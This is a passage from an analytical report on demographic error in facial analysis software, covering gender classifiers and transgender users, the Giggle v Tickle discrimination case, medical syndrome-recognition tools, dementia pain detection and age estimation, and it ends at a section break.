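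Scheuerman and colleagues thought that some people might find a label affirming. One trans woman in their sample had posted a smiling selfie while struggling with dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's gender and their body or how others treat them. The image-tagging software labeled her "lady" and "girl". Another trans woman had spent an hour getting ready and was then called "sir" in a shop. Three of the four companies' systems also got her gender wrong. The researchers inferred the labels' possible effects from the photo captions and did not show the labels to either woman, so it is not known how they would have reacted.

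### The HRT Transgender Dataset

Reducing transfer errors on transgender faces requires photographs of transgender people, but the researchers who built the best-known collection went about it badly. Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and his team built the HRT Transgender Dataset from YouTube videos in which 38 people documented the effects of hormone replacement therapy (HRT). They built it for face recognition, which matches pictures of the same person, not gender classification. Hormones can change a face enough that the matching fails. In The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017), Ricanek said he had been investigating whether a terrorist could take hormones to get across a border protected by face recognition.

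The people in the videos had made them for other transgender people. One of them, Danielle, told The Verge that such videos had helped her and she had wanted to "pay it forward". Her pictures had since appeared in scientific papers, and she said nobody had contacted her. She did not hide her identity but pointed out that a collection like this could endanger people who did, such as transgender soldiers who had not come out.

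Ricanek told The Verge that the dataset was only a list of links and that he had stopped giving access to it three years earlier. He said his team had tried to ask the people in the videos for permission "as a courtesy" but might have included some who never replied. He apologised for any pain he had caused.

Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes* (2022), obtained about 90 of the team's emails through a public records request. The emails contradicted most of that account. The university had no record of an ethics review. In 2015 one of Ricanek's collaborators told another researcher that the team had compiled the videos without the subjects' written consent. The team had approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and was still granting access in 2017. In April 2021 the full videos, not just links, were still available online without a password. They included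 some that their makers had since deleted or made private, according to Kayser-Bril, in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*.

The sources differ on the size of the dataset. Keyes and Austin counted over a million images, and Kayser-Bril reported about 10,000. Ricanek's web page gave an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 in total, so the larger number may include every video frame.

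Taking down the web page did little to withdraw the data. The other researchers who replied to Keyes and Austin said that Ricanek had never asked them to destroy their copies, and some recipients had passed the data on to students and collaborators. Pictures of the subjects before and after transition remain in published papers. Keyes and Austin traced names or contact details for 17 of the videos' makers, using little more than old links. They wrote to tell seven people that they were in the dataset, and none replied.

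Scheuerman and colleagues took much more care with their Instagram pictures, though they did not ask the people in them for permission either. They left out services such as Face++ that reserved the right to reuse customers' images, stored no usernames, and destroyed the photographs after the analysis. These steps protected the people in the pictures, but because the photographs are gone, nobody can repeat the test on newer software the way Raji and Buolamwini did with the portraits of parliamentarians.

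No one seems to have published a comparable test of commercial classifiers on transgender people since 2019, and Quaresmini and Zanotti still used the 2019 rates in 2025. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* provides the nearest recent evidence. All of the gender errors that Amazon's classifier made on people with Down syndrome were men classified as female, and its 2019 version also leaned towards "female". If this lean applies to other faces too, trans men are probably still the group that Amazon's software handles worst, but only a new test could confirm it.

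### A third label

None of these repairs would help non-binary people while the software has only two labels. In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) tried adding a third. They collected about 2,000 pictures of 67 people from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities and added them to a racially balanced set of pictures of men and women. They then retrained a two-label classifier to choose between "male", "female" and "non-binary". The original classifier had misclassified every non-binary person. The best retrained version correctly classified 91.97 percent of the pictures of non-binary people, 90.02 percent of those of men and 88.65 percent of those of women.

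The design of the experiment makes it doubtful that this result refutes the claim that nobody can read non-binary identity from a photograph. With 67 people and 2,000 pictures, each person appears about 30 times. Wu and colleagues reported using half the pictures for training, but not whether they used pictures of the same person for both training and testing. If they split the pictures at random, nearly everyone in the test data was also in the training data. The network could then score well by recognising 67 faces, without learning anything about non-binary people as a group.

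The choice of people is also a problem, because they are public figures and the three pictured in the paper are well-known drag performers. A classifier could learn to associate stage makeup and publicity photographs with "non-binary", and it would then fail on a non-binary person in a staff photograph. A fair test would use ordinary people who were not in the training data, photographed in the same settings as the men and women.

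Even if the classifier really were 92 percent accurate, most of its "non-binary" labels would be wrong in everyday use, because non-binary people are a small minority. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are non-binary and the classifier finds 9 of them. If it also gives the label to 5 percent of the other 990, it mislabels about 50 men and women, so about five in six of its "non-binary" labels are wrong.

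*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2-8B, a general image-and-text model trained on broader data than a dedicated gender classifier, to label figures in AI-generated pictures as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear/cannot tell". The model chose "nonbinary" for only 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. This is not an error rate, because the figures had no gender identity to get right. It does suggest that offering a third label changes little if the model has not learned a consistent visual pattern for it. The paper also reports a manual check of a sample of the pictures in which the model found nobody of recognisable gender. The people in them were blurred, distant or covered up, and there was no sign that the model was using "unclear" for people who looked non-binary.

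Wu and colleagues accepted that gender identity is internal and may not show in a person's appearance. They noted that some non-binary people dress in a more masculine or feminine way depending on who they are with, and others keep their identity private. They proposed replacing the three labels with a scale from femininity to masculinity. This scale could describe how a person looks in a photograph, but it would not show whether that person is non-binary.

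## Giggle: a classifier at the door of a women-only app

Most of the errors described so far happened in tests, where a wrong label had no consequences for the person in the photograph. Giggle, an Australian social network for women, used a classifier to decide who could join. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, sued the company and its founder, Sall Grover, after the software let her in and Grover removed her. The evidence in the case gives an unusually full account of how a company used a gender classifier, and most of it comes from the trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024).

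### Signing up with a selfie

An applicant gave a phone number, chose a username and uploaded a selfie. She did not have to give her name or date of birth. Software from the firm Kairos then classified the face as female or male. She got access to the app immediately if the result was female, and otherwise saw the message "oops you have not been verified please try again".

The software did not notify Giggle when it refused an applicant. Staff could look up an applicant by phone number, but they had no reason to unless she wrote to them. Grover testified that in such cases she looked at the selfie herself. She admitted people who looked female, turned away people who looked male, and asked for another photograph if she could not tell. She also testified that Giggle sometimes received hundreds or even thousands of emails from "males", and that staff routinely deleted them or left them unread.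 Staff could easily have deleted an email from a woman the software had wrongly refused along with the rest.

Staff also received a daily summary of selfies from new users the software had admitted. Grover, her mother and a friend took turns going through them and blocking anyone who looked male. Bromwich thought Grover had probably done most of this work. The check could remove men the software had let in, but it could not help women the software had refused, because the reviewers never saw their pictures. A reviewer could also mistake a woman for a man and block her.

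Soon after a test version of Giggle came out in February 2020, more than 5,000 people whom Grover judged from their selfies to be male applied to join. She said that similar waves came about every three weeks. Several men created profiles before the Kairos software was in place. Bromwich noted that Grover's figures might include transgender women, whom Grover calls men.

Grover had understood Kairos's "gender detection" to mean the detection of biological sex. She also described it as the digital equivalent of what people do every day when they perceive someone's sex. Detecting biological sex is different from imitating how people perceive it, because software that does the latter will classify some transgender women as female, as people do.

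Giggle warned in its 2020 launch notice that trans girls would have trouble being verified. Women of colour complained about the check, and their complaints are consistent with the high error rate for darker-skinned women that Raji and Buolamwini measured in Kairos's classifier.

The notice described the difficulty for trans girls as a software fault. In a blog post that July, Grover wrote that she had at first wanted to admit "transitioned" transgender women, but that around June Giggle had decided to admit none. When the software refused a transgender woman in February, it may have made a mistake by the company's own standard. By July the company wanted the same refusal, although nobody had changed the software.

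### Accuracy and threshold

According to Bromwich, the software purportedly detected gender with "94% accuracy". Grover said she chose that level to avoid turning women away over poor selfies while still refusing most men. Bromwich accepted that Grover had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards letting people in.

A customer can select a classifier's threshold but not its accuracy, which depends on the people it is tested on. The 94 may have been an accuracy figure that Grover was repeating from Kairos, or it may have been the threshold.

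If 0.94 was a threshold, its effect depends on which label it applied to. Refusing only faces that score at least 0.94 for "male" is lenient, because a man who scored 0.90 would be admitted. Admitting only faces that score at least 0.94 for "female" is strict, because a woman who scored 0.90 would be refused, though a threshold of 0.99 would be stricter. The judgments do not establish which of these Grover chose.

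Suppose the software really was 94 percent accurate, and equally accurate for women and men. Suppose also that everyone applied once and that all the applicants were cisgender, so that nobody disputed the right answer. The software would then refuse 60 of every 1,000 women and admit 60 of every 1,000 men.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters a great deal. Each of the three invented settings in the table makes 120 errors among 2,000 applicants, so all three are 94 percent accurate.

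| Setting | Women refused, out of 1,000 | Men admitted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 110 |
| Even | 60 | 60 |
| Strict | 110 | 10 |

Grover's stated aim fits the lenient setting best. That setting is 94 percent accurate on equal numbers of women and men, but its accuracy falls if most applicants are men. If 900 men and 100 women apply, it admits 99 men and refuses 1 woman, which lowers its accuracy to 90 percent. Since it also admits 99 women, half the app's members would be men until someone reviewed the selfies.

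Letting people try again also changes the numbers. If each new selfie had an independent 6 percent chance of error, about 169 of 1,000 men would get in within three attempts, and hardly any women would fail all three. Real errors are less random, and women like those a classifier mislabelled in every picture in Qiu and colleagues' test might never get in.

The 60 refusals would probably not be spread evenly among the women either. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 women have darker skin and the software refuses 22.5 percent of them, as Kairos's did in 2018. Those women would receive 45 of the 60 refusals. The 800 lighter-skinned women would receive the other 15, a rate of just under 2 percent.

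None of this gives an error rate for transgender women. Calculating one requires deciding whether admitting a transgender woman counts as an error, and Grover and Tickle disagreed about that.

### Two judgements of the same selfie

Tickle has lived as a woman since about June 2017. She had gender-affirming surgery in October 2019, and in September 2020 Queensland reissued her birth certificate, listing her sex as female. She joined Giggle in February 2021, when the software accepted her selfie. For some months she occasionally opened the app and read other people's posts, but she found few users to connect with and lost interest.

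In September or early October 2021 she found she could no longer post or read comments. Bromwich concluded that Grover had looked at the selfie, decided it showed a man, and blocked the account, most likely in September. Grover did not remember doing it but agreed this was how it would have happened. Bromwich attributed the delay to a backlog, since between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join.

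Tickle wrote to Grover on 4 October to ask for help. Grover apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to look into it personally. Tickle sent the number and several polite reminders. After Tickle also called and texted, Grover looked up the selfie and saw, in her words, "a male person". Grover told her father that a man had contacted her, and on his advice she blocked the number.

The court did not hear what score the software gave the selfie or why it accepted the picture. The result is not surprising, though, because the four classifiers that Scheuerman and colleagues tested labelled most trans women "female", and Giggle's was set to err towards admission. Two of the appeal judges, who saw the picture, thought that Tickle's hair and clothing presented her as a woman but that some of her facial features might seem at odds with that. Hair seems to influence classifiers strongly,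 so hers may have helped.

Neither the software nor Grover clearly made a technical error. "Female" matched Tickle's gender identity and the sex on her current birth certificate, but not the sex registered at her birth, which was what Grover cared about. As a prediction of how strangers would see the picture, the label was wrong about Grover, but one person's reaction is little evidence of how most people would have answered.

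### The trial

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act prohibits service providers from discriminating on several grounds, including sex and gender identity. Discrimination can be direct or indirect, but the same conduct cannot be both. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when that rule puts people with one of these characteristics at a disadvantage.

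In his August 2024 judgment, Bromwich rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. Grover had been going through many selfies quickly, and Tickle's profile did not say that she was transgender. On this evidence, Grover had excluded Tickle because she took her for a man.

The indirect discrimination claim succeeded for much the same reason. Giggle required its users to look like cisgender women in their selfies, which put transgender women at a disadvantage whether or not Grover knew who they were. Bromwich awarded Tickle A$10,000. He did not extend the finding to Grover's failure to let Tickle back in, because he saw too little evidence that Grover had made a decision about it.

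### Why judging by appearance was decisive

Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) ruled in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* that Giggle and Grover had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, first by removing her and then by refusing to readmit her.

The ruling depended on the Act's definition of gender identity, which covers a person's gender-related appearance and mannerisms as well as their own sense of who they are. The Act also forbids treating people worse because of a characteristic that people of their gender identity generally have or are generally thought to have. Abraham and Kennett identified the characteristic in this case as "male facial features". Grover had said that she removed Tickle because of how she looked in the selfie, and the appeal judges found that sufficient. Her evidence that she had simply seen a man, which had defeated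 the direct claim at trial, supported it on appeal.

Grover therefore did not need to know that Tickle was transgender. Perry gave practical reasons for reading the Act this way. People usually judge a stranger's gender from outward signs, and a victim would find it very hard to prove what the other person knew. Transgender people should not have to disclose their history to be protected. A company that refused to recognise transgender women as women could otherwise claim that it had never discriminated against one.

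The judges also rejected the idea that Giggle had applied a neutral rule about appearance. Abraham and Kennett saw no evidence that Grover cared about users' appearance except as a way to exclude people she did not regard as women. They called the supposed rule a "decision-making tool" for that purpose.

The judges relied on the change in Grover's behaviour when they considered the failure to readmit Tickle. Grover's first reply was friendly, and she had evidently assumed that "Roxy", who was asking to use a women's app, was or might be a woman. She stopped answering after she viewed the selfie, and the judges inferred that Tickle was not readmitted because of what it showed.

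The judges raised the award to A$20,000, with A$12,000 for the discrimination and A$8,000 for conduct by Grover that made the hurt worse, such as repeatedly calling Tickle a man in court when the defence did not require it. Tickle had asked for at least A$40,000, but the judges found her evidence of harm limited.

Neither court had to decide whether the Kairos software discriminated, since it had let Tickle in. But the reasoning on appeal would make it harder for a company to defend leaving the whole decision to a classifier. The software also sorts people by appearance, and its lack of information about their gender identity would probably be no better a defence than Grover's lack of knowledge was. If the company meant to keep transgender women out, a refusal by its software would look much like Grover's.

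A company that welcomed transgender women but used software that refused some of them by mistake would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination, and it could argue that the check was reasonable. A court would then consider how serious the disadvantage was, whether the company could have reduced it, and whether it was proportionate to the company's aim. Giggle mentioned this defence only in closing at the trial, without developing it, and the judges refused to let it raise the point on appeal. The case therefore leaves open whether a selfie check that wrongly refuses a known share of women can be reasonable.

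### The case for a female-only app

Grover had the idea for Giggle after therapy for sexual abuse, where she learned the value of a strong support network. She wanted to give women "a refuge away from men" where they could find flatmates, look for work or ask for advice without harassment, stalking or unwanted sexual pictures. Fourteen users gave written evidence for her defence. Months before the dispute, she had argued with Tickle on Twitter about a women's swimming pool in Sydney, though she later said she had not remembered Tickle. She expressed sympathy for transgender women who were afraid to go swimming, but thought they should find safety and companionship with one another instead of changing the rules of female spaces. Bromwich accepted that Grover's belief that Tickle is a man was genuine and not malicious.

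Her main legal argument was that sex is fixed at birth and that Giggle had excluded Tickle because of Tickle's sex. She said the app turned away everyone who looked male, whatever their gender identity. It was open to transgender men and to non-binary people registered female at birth, and many users who did not look stereotypically feminine had stayed on it. She concluded that Tickle should be compared with a cisgender man and had been treated no worse, since Giggle would have excluded him too.

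Perry and colleagues compared Tickle with a cisgender woman instead. Perry reasoned that comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the treatment she was complaining about. Abraham and Kennett conceded that the comparison with a cisgender woman only works if Tickle is a woman, since otherwise her sex could explain the exclusion just as well. They held that she is a woman in the ordinary Australian sense of the word. They cited a 1993 decision in which the same court accepted that usage for people who had undergone surgery, and noted that every state and territory now lets people change their registered sex. Parliament had also removed the Act's definitions of "man" and "woman" in 2013 so that a narrow reading would not deprive transgender women of protection. The judges did not claim that everyone agrees with this usage, and someone who rejects it will probably reject the comparison too.

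Grover also argued that women still need measures to achieve equality with men. The Act allows such "special measures", and Bromwich thought this defence might well have succeeded against a cisgender man suing over his exclusion. Giggle argued that a special measure for women could not amount to discrimination on any other ground either. Abraham and Kennett admitted that this was the more natural reading of the section by itself. They rejected it because it would, for example, let a women-only swimming class lawfully exclude lesbians on the basis that the class promoted equality between women and men. The judges held that a measure for equality between the sexes is a defence only to a claim of sex discrimination. They did not decide whether Giggle was such a measure.

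Abraham and Kennett acknowledged that the Act may limit how far people can pursue some understandings of women's rights, and said that it was not for the court to decide whether this was good. The ruling does not cover every single-sex service. In its summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia stressed that Giggle had not relied on any of the Act's general exemptions, one of which covers services that by their nature can only be provided to one sex. Organisations can also apply for an exemption. The Lesbian Action Group, which wanted to hold events without transgender women, applied and was refused, but it challenged the refusal and a single judge ruled in its favour in April 2026.

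### The High Court's refusal

Grover then sought to appeal to the High Court, Australia's highest court, which must grant special leave before hearing such an appeal. IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* reports her argument that the judgment disregarded "biological reality" and endangered women's right to single-sex spaces.

Six High Court of Australia judges dealt with the application on 10 September 2026, according to the court's page on *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). They refused it, finding that it had "insufficient prospects of success", as Nieuwoudt (2026) reported in *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle*. Equality Australia, an advocacy group that had intervened in the appeal, welcomed the result. Lyle Shelton of the Family First Party said his party was outraged, but added that courts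 interpret the laws politicians give them.

The refusal left the May ruling in force. Giggle had taken the app offline in August 2022, and Grover had testified that she would not reopen it until she was certain she could lawfully exclude everyone she regards as male.

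## Medical face analysis used on new groups of patients

Doctors use software that analyses faces to look for medical conditions, and they can confirm or rule out some of those conditions without using the face. They can therefore retrain the software on a group it handles badly and measure whether the retraining worked. By contrast, no laboratory test could have settled the disagreement between Roxanne Tickle and Sall Grover about which label was right for Tickle.

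### Down syndrome in Congolese patients

Many genetic syndromes change the face in characteristic ways. Face2Gene, a service from the company FDNA, compares a patient's photograph with what it has learned from diagnosed patients and returns a ranked list of syndromes, which the doctor can follow up with a genetic test. According to *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, an interview study from 2025, Face2Gene covers 300 syndromes and includes the right one in its first ten suggestions 90 percent of the time. FDNA reports that 2,000 clinics in 130 countries use it.

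Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017), in *Facial Dysmorphism Is Influenced by Ethnic Background*, tested the 2015 version on 19 Congolese and 20 Flemish children and teenagers with Down syndrome, two groups similar in age and sex, and on photographs of 54 African patients who had an intellectual disability but not Down syndrome. They then retrained it on 110 other African patients, half with Down syndrome, and repeated the test. The table shows how often Down syndrome appeared in the first ten suggestions.

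| Patients tested | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| African, with Down syndrome | 7 of 19 (37%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Flemish, with Down syndrome | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| African, without Down syndrome | 0 of 54 (0%) | 46 of 54 (85%) |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement in the first row but leaves out the false alarms in the third. After retraining, the software suggested Down syndrome for nearly every African patient, so a doctor would learn little from seeing it somewhere in the list. Lumaka and colleagues suspected that the training pictures caused this. The added pictures included many Africans with Down syndrome but did not represent other syndromes, so the software may have come to associate African faces in general with Down syndrome.

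The top of the list was still informative. For each group, the paper reports the average of 1 divided by the rank of Down syndrome. This average would be 1 if Down syndrome always came first and 0.1 if it always came tenth. After retraining, it was 0.88 for the African patients with Down syndrome and 0.42 for those without it. These averages and the counts in the table imply that Down syndrome came first for at least 16 of the 19 patients who had it and at most 20 of the 54 who did not. A doctor who looked only at the first suggestion would have missed few cases, but might have ordered an unnecessary test for up to 37 percent of the patients without Down syndrome.

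The groups are small, so seven correct out of 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16 and 62 percent. The rise to 18 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 16 to 14 among the Flemish patients could easily be chance. None of the patients was a newborn, although an early diagnosis matters most for counselling and care. Two authors had served on FDNA's scientific advisory board.

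### Why the genetic test matters

The study also shows that retraining the software on doctors' impressions would have been hard. Five African and five European specialists rated the faces of 127 Congolese patients with intellectual disability from photographs. The options were normal, uncertain and clearly dysmorphic, which means having several small anomalies that may point to a syndrome. The African doctors chose "clearly dysmorphic" in 290 of their 635 ratings, and the European doctors in 222 of theirs. Agreement between the two groups was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

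Lumaka and colleagues concluded that the European doctors were less able to recognise dysmorphic features in Africans. But the Europeans may have noticed the same features and wanted more of them before calling a face dysmorphic. The correlation between the ratings and the number of anomalies found in a physical examination was almost the same for both groups, 0.41 for the African raters and 0.42 for the European raters. The study can't show which group was right, because there is no independent test for whether a face is "dysmorphic".

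Software trained on these ratings would have learned the habits of whichever doctors supplied them, much as gender classifiers learn the impressions of their annotators. Down syndrome avoids this problem because a laboratory can detect its cause, extra material from chromosome 21, without seeing the patient. A Congolese child whose face looks unremarkable to a Belgian doctor still enters the training data with the correct label. A documented birth date can likewise provide a correct label for software that estimates age. The laboratory test also exposes mistakes that retraining introduces. The retrained software suggested Down syndrome for 64 of the African patients, and independent diagnoses showed that 46 of those suggestions were false alarms.

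### Other populations and rarer syndromes

A correct label helps only if the photograph shows some trace of the condition. *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases* tested Face2Gene in Colombia, where many people have Amerindian, African and European ancestry. The researchers marked 18 points on the faces of 51 patients with one of four syndromes and 79 people without them, and compared the distances between the points. The table shows the share of facial measurements that differed significantly, alongside Face2Gene's accuracy.

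| Syndrome | Facial measurements that differed | Face2Gene's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 58.2% | 100% |
| Morquio | 65.4% | Below 10% |
| Noonan | 47.7% | 66.7% |
| Neurofibromatosis type 1 | 11.4% | Below 10% |

Face2Gene failed on both Morquio syndrome and neurofibromatosis, but probably for different reasons. Neurofibromatosis barely changed the face, so more photographs might not help much. The same doubt applied to Wu and colleagues' "non-binary" label. Morquio syndrome changed the face even more than Down syndrome did, so better training data might well teach the software to recognize it. For Noonan syndrome, Face2Gene was right about every patient in a European comparison group, so the lower Colombian figure looks like a transfer error, though there were only 51 patients across four syndromes.

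Face2Gene's main engine, DeepGestalt, also has no label for a person without a syndrome. Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, tested it on 323 photographs of unaffected people. Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, appeared among the first 30 suggestions for 83 percent of them. FDNA has since developed a separate tool, D-Score, to tell patients from unaffected people. Its median score was 0.07 for the unaffected group and at least 0.96 for each group of patients. The developers could fill this gap because they had examples of people with and without a diagnosed syndrome.

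The scores DeepGestalt gives to syndromes are not probabilities either. Reiter and colleagues found that the first suggestion for a patient typically scored about 0.4, but it was correct in 56 percent of cases on average.

*GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison by ancestry. The team collected 10,980 photographs of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Of the patients, 67 percent were of European descent, 19 percent Asian and 7 percent African. The team used the collection to test GestaltMatcher, which ranks syndromes by comparing a new face with a gallery of diagnosed patients.

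On the six disorders tested in both groups, the software was 17 percentage points more accurate for Europeans. Across all disorders, it ranked the correct diagnosis first more often for Africans (62 percent of the time) than for Europeans (55 percent), but the European test pictures covered many more disorders, including very rare ones that are hard to recognise.

Lesmann and colleagues then trained the software on a European set enlarged with either more Europeans or the same number of non-Europeans. Based on the software's first suggestion alone, average accuracy across the ancestral groups was 50 percent with the European set and 67 percent with the mixed one. The sets were the same size, so the improvement came from including non-Europeans. Accuracy for European patients fell by 3.8 percentage points, although the abstract describes their results as unharmed.

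Adding non-European patients to the gallery also improved results for non-Europeans, without retraining the software or worsening results for Europeans. This matters for rare conditions because a hospital may never see enough patients to train the software on. *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval* (2026) explains that a gallery makes it possible to suggest even disorders with very few reference pictures.

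Adding a few photographs to the training data can also make a difference. In *DDX3X Syndrome*, a 2026 study of a rare disorder of brain development, adding 21 pictures raised Face2Gene's recognition rate by 30 percentage points. The syndrome was then among the leading suggestions for all eight female patients, but the software missed the only male patient both before and after retraining. One patient is little evidence, but software that has been successfully retrained can easily still fail to recognize a rare disease in someone with an unusual form of it.

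Recent papers still treat differences between populations as an unsolved problem. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, calls for testing face-analysis software on new patients from diverse populations before assuming that it works equally well for them. It recommends using the results only to suggest diagnoses. The problem is difficult partly because faces identify patients, so hospitals can't freely pool their photographs. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) warns that a central database may not cover every population or rare condition. It proposes federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model while keeping the photographs on their own computers.

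### Facial landmarks in people with dementia

Older people often have untreated pain, and those with severe dementia may be unable to report it. Staff can be trained to recognise pain from facial movements, but care homes rarely have enough trained staff to watch every resident. Researchers in Canada hoped that a camera system could detect pain and alert staff. These systems usually start by locating facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips, but the programs that do this had been trained mostly on pictures of younger, healthy people.

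Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* that these programs placed landmarks less accurately on people with dementia than on healthy people of similar age, at least when the face was turned to the camera. Much of the same team extended the test in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), using eight frontal pictures each of 44 healthy older adults and 42 with dementia. People had marked 68 points on every picture by hand. The researchers counted a picture as a success if the program's overall error was within 5 percent of the face's diagonal.

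All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia. The researchers retrained four of them on pictures from both groups, always leaving the person being tested out of the training data. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Program | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 81.5 | 61.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| AAM | 87.8 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
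| CLNF | 71.9 | 63.4 | 87.8 | 75.9 |
| CFSS | 80.1 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 36.9 |

Retraining FAN shrank the gap between the two groups from almost 20 points to 6, so Asgarian and colleagues were too pessimistic about it when they concluded that retraining improves results for both groups but cannot reduce the gap. FAN's failures on people with dementia fell from 38 percent of pictures to 10 percent. Failures on healthy people fell by a larger proportion, so people with dementia were about twice as likely as healthy people to get a bad result before retraining and about two and a half times as likely after it. Retraining CLNF improved results for both groups but widened the gap in points.

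The gap probably survived partly because the new pictures came from both groups. From them the programs learned not only about dementia but also about old age and the study's cameras and lighting, which helped everyone. The amount of data also mattered. The researchers kept most of FAN's earlier training and adjusted only its last stage, but they retrained CFSS on the small new collection alone, and it got much worse.

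The remaining errors were in places that make pain harder to detect. Before retraining, the differences between the groups were larger around the mouth, eyes and nose, where pain shows, than along the jaw and brows. The programs did worse for everyone when the head was turned, and on pictures taken from the side, none succeeded with even half of the healthy adults.

A different design may help where data are scarce. *A CNN-based multi-level face alignment approach for mitigating demographic bias* describes a system that uses separate models for different parts of the face, so that an impairment in one part need not affect the analysis of the others. The system significantly reduced the differences between healthy people and patients with stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and needed fewer training images.

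### From landmarks to pain

Placing landmarks well does not yet detect pain. Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021), in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, trained software for the whole task on videos of 47 healthy older adults and 48 with severe dementia. A physiotherapist had guided each person through movements that could reveal painful areas. Trained raters then scored the face in each frame on a scale from 0 to 16:

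Pain score = eyes closed + max(cheeks raised, eyelids tightened) + max(nose wrinkled, upper lip raised) + brows lowered

Eye closure scores 0 or 1, and each other movement scores from 0 to 5. "Max" means that only the stronger of the two movements counts.

The software compared each frame with a picture of the same person at rest, as human raters do. This kept it from counting someone's ordinary wrinkles as a grimace. When the researchers trained it with resting pictures of other people instead, the correlation between its scores and the raters' scores for people with dementia dropped from 0.48 to 0.32.

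They also tested whether the software could tell pain from no pain, counting a score of 2 or more as pain. They reported an F1 score, which is high only if the software catches most of the painful moments and is right most of the times it detects pain. The table compares the software's results with those of a second human rater, who scored videos of 25 of the participants.

| Measure, with 1 as the best possible result | Dementia | Healthy |
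|---|---|---|
| Software's correlation, single frames | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Software's correlation, 20-second periods | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Software's F1, single frames | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Software's F1, 20-second periods | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's F1, single frames | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Second rater's F1, 20-second periods | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Rezaei and colleagues reported that looking at longer periods closed the gap, but this was true only of the correlation, which was higher for people with dementia. The software was still worse for them at the yes-or-no decision that would summon a nurse. It did better than the available alternatives, though. OpenFace, a widely used free program, reached a single-frame correlation of only 0.18 in both groups, and a commercial program did so badly that the researchers left its results out.

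The human raters who labelled the videos agreed less about pain in people with dementia than in healthy people, so some of what counts as the software's error may be their disagreement. The scale also records facial expression rather than pain itself, so a resident who hurts without grimacing scores 0. Retraining the software on more videos scored this way would make it miss pain like hers.

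## Facial age estimation for asylum seekers and teenagers

A genuine birth certificate establishes a person's age but not their gender, so an age estimator's mistakes are easier to count than a gender classifier's. However, the people whose age officials most want to estimate tend to have no birth certificate. Mistakes are also hard to remove, because people of the same age can look years apart.

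### How an age estimator works

An age estimator works like a gender classifier, except that developers train it on photographs of people of known age and it returns a number of years instead of a label. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, stresses that the software differs from facial recognition because it does not identify anyone or search a database.

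The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error. The tester takes the difference between each person's estimated and true age, ignores whether it is too high or too low, and averages the results:

Mean absolute error = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) / n

An estimator that takes one 17-year-old for 20 and another for 14 has a mean absolute error of three years.

Because the errors are that large, a shop that must not sell alcohol to under-18s sets a "challenge age" above 18, often 25, and asks anyone who appears younger for other proof of age. The gap between the legal limit and the challenge age is the buffer.

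Suppose an estimator's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their average size is three years. The table shows how it would treat people who turn 17 or 20 today.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds taken for adults | 20-year-olds asked for other proof |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 40% | 30% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% |
| 25 | 2% | 91% |

The seven-year buffer stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but only because it also stops nearly all 20-year-olds. This is a minor inconvenience for a 20-year-old who can prove their age with a driving licence.

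The mean absolute error does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. An estimator that overestimated everyone's age by exactly three years would also have a mean absolute error of three years, but it would classify all of these 17-year-olds as adults at a challenge age of 18 and none of them at 21.

It also hides differences between groups. Suppose the errors average two years for half of the 17-year-olds and four years for the other half. With no buffer, the software classifies 34 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second as adults. With a challenge age of 25, those figures fall to 0.07 percent and 5.5 percent, so almost all the children still misclassified are in the second group.

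### NIST's tests by sex, age and region of birth

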